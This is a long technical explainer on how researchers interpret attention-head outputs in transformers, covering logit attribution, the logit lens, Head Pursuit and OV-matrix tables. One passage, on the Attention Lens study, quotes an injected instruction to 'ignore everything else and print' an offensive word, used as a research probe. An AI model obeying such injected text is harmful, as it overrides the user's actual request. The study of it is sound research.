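# How to interpret what attention heads contribute in transformer models: raw outputs, vocabulary projections and causal paths

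## What an attention head adds to the residual stream

A transformer, the neural-network design behind almost every current language model, keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in a text. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Each head computes a new vector for each position and adds it to the one already there. A large model contains thousands of heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out step by step what trained networks compute, want to know what any one of those added vectors means.

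Researchers agree on the arithmetic that produces the vector an attention head adds to the residual stream, but they disagree about how to interpret that vector. Some project it onto the model's vocabulary. Others trace which later components it affects, or look for structure in its raw values. Some distrust any interpretation that hasn't been tested by changing the vector and measuring the effect on the model's prediction.

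### From tokens to logits

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of fifty thousand entries or more. An embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for the token at each position in the text becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Older models also add a vector that marks the position. Most recent models introduce position information later, inside the attention step (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

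From then on each layer adds to the stream, and nothing overwrites it:

final stream at position i = token embedding + all head outputs at i + all MLP outputs at i

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers on this sum, and most later work on heads follows it. They describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through it. A vector that a head adds in layer 5 is still a term of the sum in layer 50, unless some later component adds its negative. (They saw hints that this happens: some neurons add a vector that points almost exactly away from the one they respond to.)

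The other half of each layer is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. It consists of many neurons, typically four for each dimension of the residual stream. Each neuron has a vector of input weights, which determines what it responds to, and a vector of output weights. The model takes the dot product of the residual stream with the input weights, then applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative results with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its output weights by this activation and adds them to the stream. Many current models use smoother functions than ReLU and a second, gating set of input weights, but each neuron still compares the stream with its input weights and adds a multiple of its output weights.

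After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final stream into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. Each token has a vector in this matrix, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the stream. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities for the next token.

This account leaves out normalisation, which the model applies to the stream before each attention block, each MLP and the unembedding. RMSNorm, a common variant, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies the result by learned scales. The 2021 framework omits this step. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also omits it, with the usual justification that the learned scales can be merged into the next weight matrix and that, for a fixed input, the rest is a single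 number that rescales every contribution equally. That is reasonable as long as the input is fixed, but the number depends on everything in the stream, so removing a head also changes, usually slightly, the scale at which later layers receive all the other contributions.

### The head output

The residual-stream vector at position j, written x_j, is a row of d numbers. A head has four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V each map this vector to a much smaller head size, often 64 or 128, and W_O maps the head's result back to d numbers.

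The head first computes how strongly position i should attend to each position j. It turns x_i into a query and x_j into a key, and takes their dot product:

score_ij = (x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K) / √(head size)

Softmax over j turns the scores into attention weights A_ij, which are positive and sum to 1. In the language models discussed here, j includes only position i and earlier positions, so position i receives no information from later text.

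Then comes the part that matters for the stream. The head computes a value vector for each position, v_j = x_j W_V. It averages these with the attention weights, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. It multiplies the average by the output matrix, h_i = r_i W_O. Because multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then adding, the three steps collapse into one line:

h_i = Σ_j A_ij x_j W_V W_O

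This h_i is the head output, the vector whose meaning is in dispute.

Descriptions of transformers often make it look as if no such separate vector existed. The original 2017 design lays the averages r from all heads of a layer end to end and multiplies the long row by one large output matrix. The result is the same. Take two heads. The long row is r_1 followed by r_2, and the large matrix is a block W_O1 stacked on top of a block W_O2. In a matrix product each entry of the row multiplies only the matrix row at the same place, so the entries of r_1 meet only W_O1 and those of r_2 meet only W_O2:

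(r_1 followed by r_2) × (W_O1 above W_O2) = r_1 W_O1 + r_2 W_O2

Implementations combine the heads into one large multiplication because it runs faster on the hardware. Mathematically, each head computes its own vector and adds it to the residual stream independently of the other heads in its layer. This also holds in recent designs such as grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses. Several heads share the same keys and values, but each still has its own attention weights and its own block of the output matrix.

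### Where a head attends and what it writes

The four matrices act in pairs. The attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so it depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product W_Q W_Kᵀ, the QK matrix, which determines where the head attends. W_V and W_O affect what the head writes only through their product W_V W_O, the OV matrix. Both products are d by d, but each passes its input through only 64 or 128 dimensions, so a head can read and write only a small part of what the residual stream can hold.

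Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how separate a head's attention weights are from the information it moves. They imagine running the model once, storing every attention weight, then running it again with the stored weights instead of computing new ones. In the second run, each head is a linear map from the stream vectors it attends to, and the stored weights and the OV matrix fully determine that map.

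Because where a head attends is separate from what it writes, a head that helps predict some phrases can also promote wrong ones. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports examples in one-layer models. Suppose a head attends from both "in" and "at" back to an earlier "keep", and its output then raises the logits of "mind" and "bay". This helps predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But the output depends only on the source token, "keep", and the attention weight, so the current word can affect it only through that weight. The head must therefore also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

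An attention map, which shows which words a head attends to, therefore displays only the A_ij part of the formula. How much position j contributes also depends on the length of the vector x_j W_V W_O, and on whether that vector points in the same direction as the vectors from other positions or cancels against them.

Attention weights can overstate how much information a head moves, and the first token of a text is the standard example. Many heads put a large share of their attention on it, whatever it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured value vectors in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The value vector at the first position was typically between 5 and 30 percent as long as an ordinary one in the same head. Despite the large attention weights,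 these heads therefore mostly move very little information about the first token.

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, turned the missing factors into a measure. The share of a head's output that comes from position j is

c_ij = A_ij × (length of x_j W_V W_O / length of h_i) × cosine of the angle between them

The shares add up to 1 across positions, and a share is negative when a token's vector opposes the total. They also tested whether the measure picks out tokens that matter. In four models of seven to eight billion parameters, they set the transformed values of the top-ranked tokens to zero at every layer and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. At every removal rate they tried, predictions worsened more when they ranked tokens by a version of the share computed over all heads in a layer than when they ranked them by attention weight. They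 excluded attention sinks because removing them would have distorted the comparison, so the main result concerns ordinary content words.

Even a perfect version of this measure describes only how a head's output is formed. Two heads that built the same vector from entirely different words would have the same effect on everything downstream. Finding out what that effect is requires interpreting h_i itself.

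### Why the raw vector is hard to read

A head's output is a vector of d numbers, where d ranges from hundreds in a small model to tens of thousands in the largest. In theory, none of these numbers means anything on its own, which makes the output harder to interpret than its length alone would.

The individual coordinates of a head's output have no special meaning, because every component reads the residual stream through a matrix and writes to it through a matrix. One could rotate the whole space, apply the matching rotation to every matrix in the model, and get a network that behaves identically even though the coordinates of its vectors have changed. This property is usually described by saying that the residual stream has no privileged basis. MLP neurons are different because ReLU acts on each of them separately, so it is at least sensible to ask what neuron 2,918 responds to.

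In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied the rotation to a model whose normalisation step works the same way after any rotation, and its predictions barely changed. But in an ordinary model with 200 million parameters, they also found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. By elimination, they suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it adjusts its step size separately for each parameter. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, reporting that a small model trained with plain gradient descent instead showed no special axes.

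Some of the odd coordinates affect the model's predictions, at least in the last layer. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, examined that layer in eight models and found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in each, out of 3,584 to 5,120. In most of the models, these dimensions push predictions towards very common words such as "the" and "a". Setting 36 of them to zero in Pythia-12B cut its accuracy at predicting the next word from 43.0 to 34.3 percent, while zeroing as many random dimensions barely changed it. In two of the eight models, the outliers hardly mattered. The several thousand other coordinates in each model are as uninformative as the theory predicts.

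If coordinates are the wrong unit, directions are the obvious replacement. Researchers use the word "feature" for a direction in the space that stands for one property of the text, such as being in French, naming a city or having an open bracket. If each dimension held one feature and the features were all at right angles, a person could find the axes and read off the values. But models appear to hold far more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

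*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how superposition arises in a tiny network. The researchers trained the network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When all the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network represented more than two, using overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, so one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. The benefit of representing more features outweighs this interference if features are seldom active together and the ReLU removes small amounts of noise.

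Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that even when a space holds many more directions than its number of dimensions, d, the directions can still be close to perpendicular. Their typical overlap is about 1/√d, or 1/64 for a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. They checked the unembedding vectors of four open model families and found that the average squared overlap shrinks roughly as 1/d. Their test counts each vocabulary token as a feature, so it shows that the vocabulary alone has more features than the space has dimensions, but it doesn't cover more abstract features.

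The main evidence for abstract features comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applied them to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The result was millions of interpretable features in a stream with far fewer dimensions, which *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats as direct evidence of superposition. Barez and colleagues rightly still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, because dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

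Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the residual stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one, and about as many in later layers will read from it. With so many neurons sharing the stream, a head's output is probably a blend of several features. Its dot product with almost any other vector will be slightly different from zero, so a small value may be only interference.

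### Paris and Rome

A three-dimensional example is enough to show where the interpretations differ. It omits normalisation and biases, and its residual stream contains only what is described below.

A head writes (2, 1, 0) to the residual stream. The token "Paris" has the unembedding vector (1, 0, 0), and "Rome" has (0, 0, 1). A later layer has one ReLU neuron with input weights (0, 3, −1) and output weights (0, 0, 2). The head's output is the neuron's only input.

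The head output has a dot product of 2 with the unembedding vector for Paris and 0 with the one for Rome. Projected directly into the vocabulary this way, the head favours Paris.

The dot product of the stream with the neuron's input weights is 0×2 + 3×1 − 1×0 = 3. This is positive, so the neuron has an activation of 3 and adds 3 × (0, 0, 2) = (0, 0, 6) to the stream. The final stream is (2, 1, 6), and the logits are 2 for Paris and 6 for Rome. If these were the only two tokens in the vocabulary, the model would give Rome a probability of about 98 percent. Without the neuron, it would give Paris about 88 percent.

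Removing the head removes both. The stream stays at zero, the neuron stays off, and the loss is 2 for Paris and 6 for Rome. On this evidence, the head favours Rome.

The head affects Rome's logit only through the second coordinate of its output, which is 1. Both tokens' unembedding vectors are zero in that coordinate, so projecting the head's output onto the vocabulary discards the part that decides the answer. The second coordinate is not special in itself. If we rotate the whole model a quarter turn in its first two dimensions, the head writes (−1, 2, 0), the vector for Paris becomes (0, 1, 0), and the neuron's input weights become (−3, 0, −1). The rotation changes both nonzero numbers in the head's output, but the dot products are still 2 and 3 and the logits are still 2 and 6.

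The effect of removing the head changes again if another component also writes to the residual stream, even though the head still writes (2, 1, 0). Suppose that component writes (0, 0, 3), a push of 3 towards Rome, before the neuron's layer. The neuron now receives 3 − 3 = 0 and stays off. The logits are 2 for Paris and 3 for Rome. Removing the head lowers the Paris logit by 2 and leaves the Rome logit unchanged.

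Each method of interpreting heads measures a different quantity in this example. Direct logit attribution, which splits the final logits into the amounts that each component wrote, gives the head its 2 for Paris. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) interprets heads through neurons whose meaning is already known, and its head attribution score is the 3. Another method studies the output vector directly by collecting the head's outputs over many texts and looking for recurring directions, with (2, 1, 0) as one sample. Ablation, which replaces the head's output with zero or another value, gives the losses of 2 and 6. Tracing the path from head to neuron to logit explains why those losses differ from the direct logit attribution.

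These numbers are all correct, but they differ because a real head's output, like the one in this example, can contain some information that the final layer uses and other information that the layers in between use. Three disputes depend on how often this happens, which is an empirical question: whether the middle layers use the same coordinates as the output at all, whether a head's direct effect on the logits can be used to estimate its total effect, and whether a head that favours Rome in one text will reliably do so in another.

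## Reading a head's output as words

In the Paris and Rome example, direct logit attribution gave the head a score of 2 for Paris and missed its effect on Rome. Many researchers still start with this method because it is exact for the direct part of a head's effect and requires no training. A head's output is one term of the final residual stream, so the unembedding matrix can translate it into tokens.

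### The logit lens

The practice began with whole layers. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) took the residual stream at points throughout GPT-2's 48 layers and multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. This technique, which the post named the logit lens, gives a list of guesses at the next token for each layer.

Many of the lists made sense. The earliest layers gave nonsense or words that merely fitted the grammar. Later guesses moved towards the final prediction, often getting close to it long before the last layer. For example, in a test on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, an early guess after "We train GPT-3, an aut" was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive".

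The same post shows that the lens can miss information. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word reaches the top of the list only in the last few layers. The model must have carried the information needed to copy the word in some form that the lens did not show. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method shows only part of what the stream contains.

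The post suggests two reasons why a middle layer might resemble the output. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither guarantees a resemblance, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same predictions. The lens would then show nonsense. Researchers disagree about how far real models depart from the output's coordinates.

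### One head's share of a logit

For a single head, the argument depends only on the final sum and a way to handle normalisation, not on what middle layers look like.

Let x be the final residual stream at the position where the model makes its prediction, and let s be the root mean square of its entries. Let g be the learned scales of the final normalisation, often called the gain, and u_y the unembedding vector of token y. With RMSNorm, the model computes

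logit_y = (g ⊙ x / s) · u_y

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Merging the gain into the unembedding vector, u′_y = g ⊙ u_y, leaves

logit_y = (x · u′_y) / s

Since x is a sum over components, the logit splits into one number for each of them. The number for a head with output h is

share of the head in logit_y = (h · u′_y) / s

We have to use the same s for every component, the one from the model's actual run. If we normalised each head's output by its own size, the shares would no longer add up to the logit. GPT-2 uses an older normalisation, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the mean is linear, so we can still split the logit by component. The bias adds a fixed amount to each token's logit that isn't part of any component's share.

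In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) confirmed that the shares sum to the final logit in Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, then used them to study why the model breaks instructions such as "do not use the word Paris". On prompts where the forbidden word was the natural answer, the last layer's attention lowered that word's logit by 1.2 when the model obeyed and by 0.8 when it didn't. The last layer's MLP raised it by 9.7 and 12.4, respectively. All four numbers are in the same units, so they can be compared directly, and the MLP accounts for most of the difference between the two cases.

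We can read a head's output as words by computing the head's share for every token in the vocabulary and sorting the results. The sorted list shows which words the head most promotes and most suppresses.

All of this concerns only a head's direct effect. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits as W_U(a + R(a)), where a is the head's output, W_U is the unembedding matrix and R is everything that later layers compute. Direct logit attribution keeps only W_U a. It can also mislead when later heads erase what earlier ones wrote, as Janiak et al. found in a four-layer model in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*.

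Exact shares can also be uninformative. The post *Logit prisms* found that in Gemma-2B, the current token's embedding makes a large positive contribution to the logits and the first attention layer makes an equally large negative one. This is probably because the model uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so every token initially predicts itself strongly and the next layer has to cancel that prediction. A commenter objected that projecting early layers onto the vocabulary usually gives nonsense. The author replied that the aim was to rewrite the output as a sum of terms. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it drops the claim that each term has a readable meaning.

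### Comparing two answers

A single logit is hard to interpret because softmax depends only on differences. Adding 5 to every logit changes no probability, so a head that raises "Mary" by 5 and every other token by 5 has done nothing. The usual remedy is to compare two answers. For any two tokens,

log p(Mary) − log p(John) = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

and a head's share of the difference is h · (u′_Mary − u′_John) / s.

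The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, applies this to GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads. The prompts have the form "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Across eight prompts, the right name's logit exceeds the wrong one's by 3.552 on average, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Projecting the final stream by hand gives the same 3.552. Each pair of names appears twice, with the roles swapped, to cancel the effect of the final bias, which alone favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit.

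Only a few heads strongly affect the model's preference for the right name. Heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 contribute most of that preference, and both attend to the right name earlier in the sentence. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 strongly reduce it. Head 7 multiplies the odds of the wrong name over the right one by seven. An attention map alone wouldn't distinguish the helpful heads from the harmful ones, since both groups attend to the same word.

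The choice of comparison determines what is measured. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) compares a capital city that the model memorised in training with one given in the prompt, which separates heads that favour the memorised city from heads that favour the one in the prompt. But comparing two answers hides anything that raises both equally. In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda point out that comparing Mary with John leaves out how the model determines that a name should come next. They instead measured each answer against the average over the vocabulary, and found heads that a comparison between two countries would have missed.

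### Splitting a share by source position

A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, so its share of a logit splits further. Position j contributes

A_ij × (x_j W_V W_O · u′_y) / s

which is the attention weight multiplied by how far the information from that position points towards token y. Chughtai and colleagues used this split on Pythia-2.8b with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They classed a head as a subject head if the subject's tokens ("The Colosseum") contributed on average more than ten times as much to the correct answer as the relation's tokens ("is in the country of"), and as a relation head if the ratio went the other way.

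Subject heads promote facts about the subject whatever the question. For example, one still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country. Relation heads promote many countries, largely regardless of which one is correct. Mixed heads do both, and their two contributions would look like one confusing list if they weren't split by position. The correct answer ranks highest because it is the token that both kinds of contribution promote. Replacing the outputs of the top few relation heads with outputs from another run did not lower performance on average, which supports the view that these heads don't depend on the subject. Preliminary results suggested that this independence is weaker in larger models.

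The stream at position j is also a sum, so the split can go back one more step. For a question about the capital of France, *Logit prisms* traced part of the logit for "Paris" to head 6 in layer 15 of Gemma-2B, then to the position of "France", and finally to the embedding of "France". The same chain of matrices also mapped other country names to their capitals.

That case is unusually clean. By the middle of the network, a position can hold information about words other than its own, so the stream at "country" may contain a good deal about the Colosseum. Chughtai and colleagues saw such leakage even in their short prompts, and they warn that the split may mislead in longer ones.

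Attribution is still useful in practice. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, used it to find heads that follow the wrong instruction. Suppose the system prompt, which should take priority, specifies English and the user asks for French. For the first token of the answer, they added up each head's shares from the system prompt and from the user's request. Where the user's total was larger by a set margin, they enlarged the head's value vectors at the system prompt's positions and shrank those at the user's. On one set of conflicts, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt from 6.8 to 83.5 percent. On another, it raised the rate for a 70-billion-parameter model from 4.9 to 92 percent. The edits also change what later layers receive, so these results are better evidence that attribution can identify which heads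 to edit than that it measures their whole influence.

### A trained translation for each head

The unembedding matrix was trained to decode the final residual stream, but a middle-layer head may write its output in a form that suits a different component. In *Attention Lens*, Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a separate matrix, or lens, for every head in GPT-2 Small. Each lens has about 38 million parameters and turns one head's output into scores for the whole vocabulary. The researchers trained it to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between those scores and the model's final prediction. The 144 lenses together have about 5.5 billion parameters, over thirty times as many as the model, and took roughly 14,000 GPU hours to train.

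The lens's word lists look richer than those from the unembedding matrix. When the researchers asked the model to correct the grammar of "The apple are red", the lens for head 8 in layer 9 produced mostly punctuation and common words. When they added an instruction to ignore everything else and print "Nazi", the same lens produced "German", "Holocaust" and "Reich".

This is hard to interpret, because a lens is trained to predict the model's answer from any clue in the head's output. If the output merely correlates with an answer that other components produce, the lens will still list that answer. Here, a lens that had learned to recognise the prompt's topic would give the same list whether or not the head helped to produce the word. Projecting the output through the unembedding matrix can miss what a head does through later layers, but it can't show a direct effect that the head doesn't have.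 Sakarvadia and colleagues had not yet tested their lenses quantitatively, and they suspected that matching the final prediction might be the wrong goal for attention heads.

### Head Pursuit

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) returns to the unembedding matrix but uses it differently. A list of top tokens for one vector has two weaknesses: it describes only one input, and it tends to fill up with near-duplicates because similar tokens have similar unembedding vectors.

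Their method collects a head's outputs over many prompts, averaging over the tokens in each prompt, and treats the unembedding matrix as a dictionary with one entry per token. It then looks for a few entries that together reproduce all the outputs as well as possible. The algorithm, simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, comes from signal processing:

1. Take the dot product of every token's vector with every output, ignore the signs, and add up the results for each token.
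2. Select the token with the largest total.
3. Refit all the outputs as combinations of the tokens selected so far, with separate amounts for each output, by least squares.
4. Subtract the fit, and repeat from step 1 on what remains.

A small example shows the effect of the subtraction. Let "July" have the vector (1, 0), "June" (0.8, 0.6) and "nine" (0, 1), and let a head write (5, 1) on one prompt and (3, −1) on another. The absolute dot products, summed over both prompts, are 8 for "July", 6.4 for "June" and 2 for "nine", so an ordinary ranking puts the two months on top. Pursuit selects "July" and subtracts its component, which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). It then selects "nine", which scores 2 against 1.2 for "June", and the two selected tokens reproduce both outputs exactly. Averaging the outputs first would have given (4, 0), which has no component along "nine". Because the head raises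 "nine" on one prompt and lowers it on the other, a token's presence in the list means that the head affects it, but doesn't show in which direction.

The logit lens amounts to the first step of this procedure on a single input. The top five tokens for four heads of Mistral-7B, on questions from the TriviaQA dataset, were as follows. Entries that look identical are different tokens in the model's vocabulary.

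| Head | Head Pursuit | Logit lens, most frequent top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 18, head 27 | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
| Layer 24, head 20 | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| Layer 25, head 14 | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
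| Layer 30, head 28 | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u, u, n, 9 |

These heads were hand-picked, and tidy word lists prove little by themselves, because the dictionary has more entries than the stream has dimensions and could reproduce almost any vector with enough tokens. Interventions give better evidence. Basile and colleagues restricted the dictionary to words for one concept, such as country names, and ranked heads by how much of the variation in their outputs those words could explain. They then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs while the model ran, and did the same to random heads from the same layers as controls.

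Reversing eight of Mistral-7B's heads, 0.8 percent of the total, made its answers to questions about countries noticeably worse and affected other answers less. Reversing random heads made no significant difference. Reversing heads chosen by average logit lens score damaged both kinds of answer equally, so those heads matter for answering questions in general. On toxic text, the advantage over the logit lens was smaller. Reversing 32 heads cut the number of toxic responses to 66 percent of the original on one set of prompts and 49 percent on another, compared with 71 and 68 percent for heads chosen by the logit lens. With eight heads, the logit lens did slightly better on one of the two sets.

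The method also worked on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which gives written answers to questions about images. Reversing 16 heads selected for colour words removed 82 percent of those words from its captions, while a standard score of caption quality fell by 9 percent. When the researchers multiplied the outputs of 32 such heads by five, the number of colour words more than doubled. Three other vision-language models gave broadly similar results, but the effects were less specific when the researchers changed many heads at once. In Gemma3-12B, reversing 32 random heads cut accuracy on traffic signs to 41 percent of normal.

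These experiments show that vocabulary projection can find heads that matter for a concept, but not that the heads act on the words directly. A reversed output also reaches every later layer, as Basile and colleagues note, and some of the effect may come from those layers.

### Sudoku digits and repeated names

Vocabulary projection works especially well when the vocabulary has a token for what the head does. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps of solved Sudoku puzzles, and it learned to complete 97.5 percent of new grids. The model's vocabulary has 729 placement tokens, one for each combination of cell and digit, plus a few markers.

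Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one part of the grid, such as a box or three neighbouring columns. Direct logit attribution shows that these heads apply the rule against repeats. If a digit already appears in a column, a head that covers the column lowers the logits for placing that digit anywhere else in it, and if the digit is absent, the head raises them.

If this reading is right, removing such a head should make illegal moves in its region more likely. The researchers tested three heads by replacing each one's output with its average over many puzzles. The logits of illegal placements rose by 1.43, 1.69 and 0.94 in the heads' own regions and fell by 0.11 to 0.22 in comparable regions elsewhere. Replacing an output also changes everything computed downstream, so the test measured each head's total effect, and the direct reading correctly predicted its direction. Fewer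 heads can be read this way in ordinary language. English has no token for "this name has already appeared", so a head that writes that information for later layers will have no obvious word at the top of its list.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) studies the John and Mary task in a model small enough for attribution to be complete. The model has one layer, two heads, no MLP and no normalisation, so no later component can alter the heads' output. Its vocabulary is six names and two markers. It sees two names, then one of them again, and must produce the other. A version with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half, while the two-head model was always right.

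Neither head's output makes much sense alone. One writes roughly the sum of the vectors for the two names, which promotes the right and wrong answers equally. The other writes roughly their difference, right minus wrong, which pushes the repeated name below names that never appeared in the text. Added together, they leave only the right answer:

(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

The real outputs are less tidy than this, since the difference head also writes some of the sum. But even in the idealised version, each head's share of the right name's lead depends on which name it is compared with. If each name's vector affects only its own logit, the right name's logit is 2 higher than the repeated name's, and the difference head accounts for all of that lead. The right name's logit is also 2 higher than each absent name's, but each head contributes half of that lead.

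## Reading a head from its weights

The methods in the previous section use a head's outputs on particular texts, so they miss anything the head does only on other texts. The OV matrix is the same for every text, so researchers can apply it to the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and list what the head would write for each one, without running the model.

### A table of tokens by tokens

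The calculation multiplies three matrices:

M = E W_VO U

Here E is the embedding matrix, W_VO the OV matrix and U the unembedding matrix. The result is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and the entry for tokens s and t is

M_st = e_s W_V W_O · u_t

where e_s is the embedding of s and u_t the unembedding vector of t. Row s therefore scores how strongly the head promotes each token when it reads s. This is the share of a logit that comes from one source position, with the attention weight set to 1, normalisation left out, and the token's embedding in place of the residual stream vector.

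Elhage and colleagues introduced this table in their 2021 framework, for models with attention layers but no MLPs. In a one-layer model of this kind, a head reads plain embeddings and no later component alters its output, so the table exactly describes the head's effect once it attends to a token, apart from biases and normalisation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries for each head.

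"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes each head in its one-layer models with a matrix M, which gives the effect of reading each token on every token's logit. The largest entries mostly showed copying, in which reading a token raises that token's own logit. Because M has billions of entries, the paper used eigenvalues to measure copying. An eigenvector of M is a weighted combination of tokens that M turns into a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If it is positive, the tokens in the combination raise their own logits as a group. A random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but in 10 of the model's 12 heads the eigenvalues were predominantly positive. This is good evidence of copying but not proof. For example, a matrix with the rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet its first token lowers its own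 logit.

### From toy models to GPT-2

In a deeper model, a head reads vectors that earlier layers have already changed. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, argued that a token-to-token table still makes sense there. Their argument assumes that the vocabulary projection of a residual stream vector x, which is xU, is meaningful at every layer. Let U′ be a matrix that undoes the projection, so that UU′ is the identity. Then

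x W_VO U = (xU)(U′ W_VO U)

The left side is the vocabulary projection of what the head writes after attending to x, and the right side is the vocabulary projection of x itself, multiplied by a token-to-token table. So if x is readable as a list of tokens, the table shows how the head turns that list into another.

The identity is exact for a true inverse such as the pseudo-inverse, but people read only the top of each list, and the pseudo-inverse works badly with shortened lists. Dar and colleagues took random pairs of vectors, kept only the 1,000 highest vocabulary scores of one vector in each pair, and tried to recover the pair's dot product. On a similarity scale where 1 is perfect, the pseudo-inverse scored 0.10 and the transpose of the matrix scored 0.83, so they used the transpose. GPT-2 has the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the transpose gives M again. However, the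 identity that justifies the table holds only approximately with the transpose.

The researchers examined the 50 largest entries for heads in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. In one head, reading "Hug" promotes "Hughes" and "McC" promotes "McCain". Another pairs the first letter of a word with its last token, as in "G" and "vernment". A third completes set phrases, so that "on" promotes "behalf" and "under" promotes "regime". They chose these heads by hand, so the lists show that some heads can be read this way, but not how many.

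A comparison between two models is more persuasive. Dar and colleagues took two copies of BERT, an older language model, trained the same way from different random starting points. The copies' weights can't be compared directly because the residual stream has no privileged basis, but both copies share a vocabulary. After projection onto that vocabulary, weights from a given layer of one copy tended to match those from the same layer of the other, for all four attention matrices and the MLP weights. Without the projection, the matches looked random.

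In a further experiment, the researchers trained the top layers of GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the weight changes onto the vocabulary. Changes to the query, key and value weights often gave words such as "amazing" and "masterpiece". Changes to the output weights did not, although one would most expect to find words there, because those weights write to the residual stream.

### Scoring heads for known relations

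Looking at the largest entries of M has two drawbacks. Tokens with long embedding vectors get large scores whatever the head does, and a few rows can supply all the top entries. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduces a more systematic method called MAPS, which can find the heads that perform a known operation or identify the main operations of a given head.

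For the first, they represent an operation as a list of token pairs. "Country to capital", for instance, includes France and Paris, Egypt and Cairo, and so on. A head's relation score is the share of pairs (s, t) for which t is among the k highest entries in row s:

relation score = (number of pairs with t in the top k of row s) / (number of pairs)

Suppose that part of a head's table looked like this, and that no other token scored higher in any row.

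| Token read | Paris | Cairo | Santiago |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Egypt | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Chile | 4 | 1 | 3 |

With k = 1, the head gets France and Egypt right and Chile wrong, so its score is 2/3. With k = 2, Santiago also counts and the score is 1. A long embedding for "France" doesn't affect the score, because it multiplies the whole row by the same number and entries are ranked only within their row. To find heads that suppress the capital instead, Elhelo and Geva reverse the signs and look for the target among the lowest entries.

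They tested 20 relations in four groups: algorithmic (such as a word to its first letter), knowledge, linguistic (such as an adjective to its comparative) and translation. The six models were GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. They set k to 10 for most relations and to 1 for copying, except in the Llama models, where they used 25 and 3 because a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens has more variants of the same word that can take up the top places.

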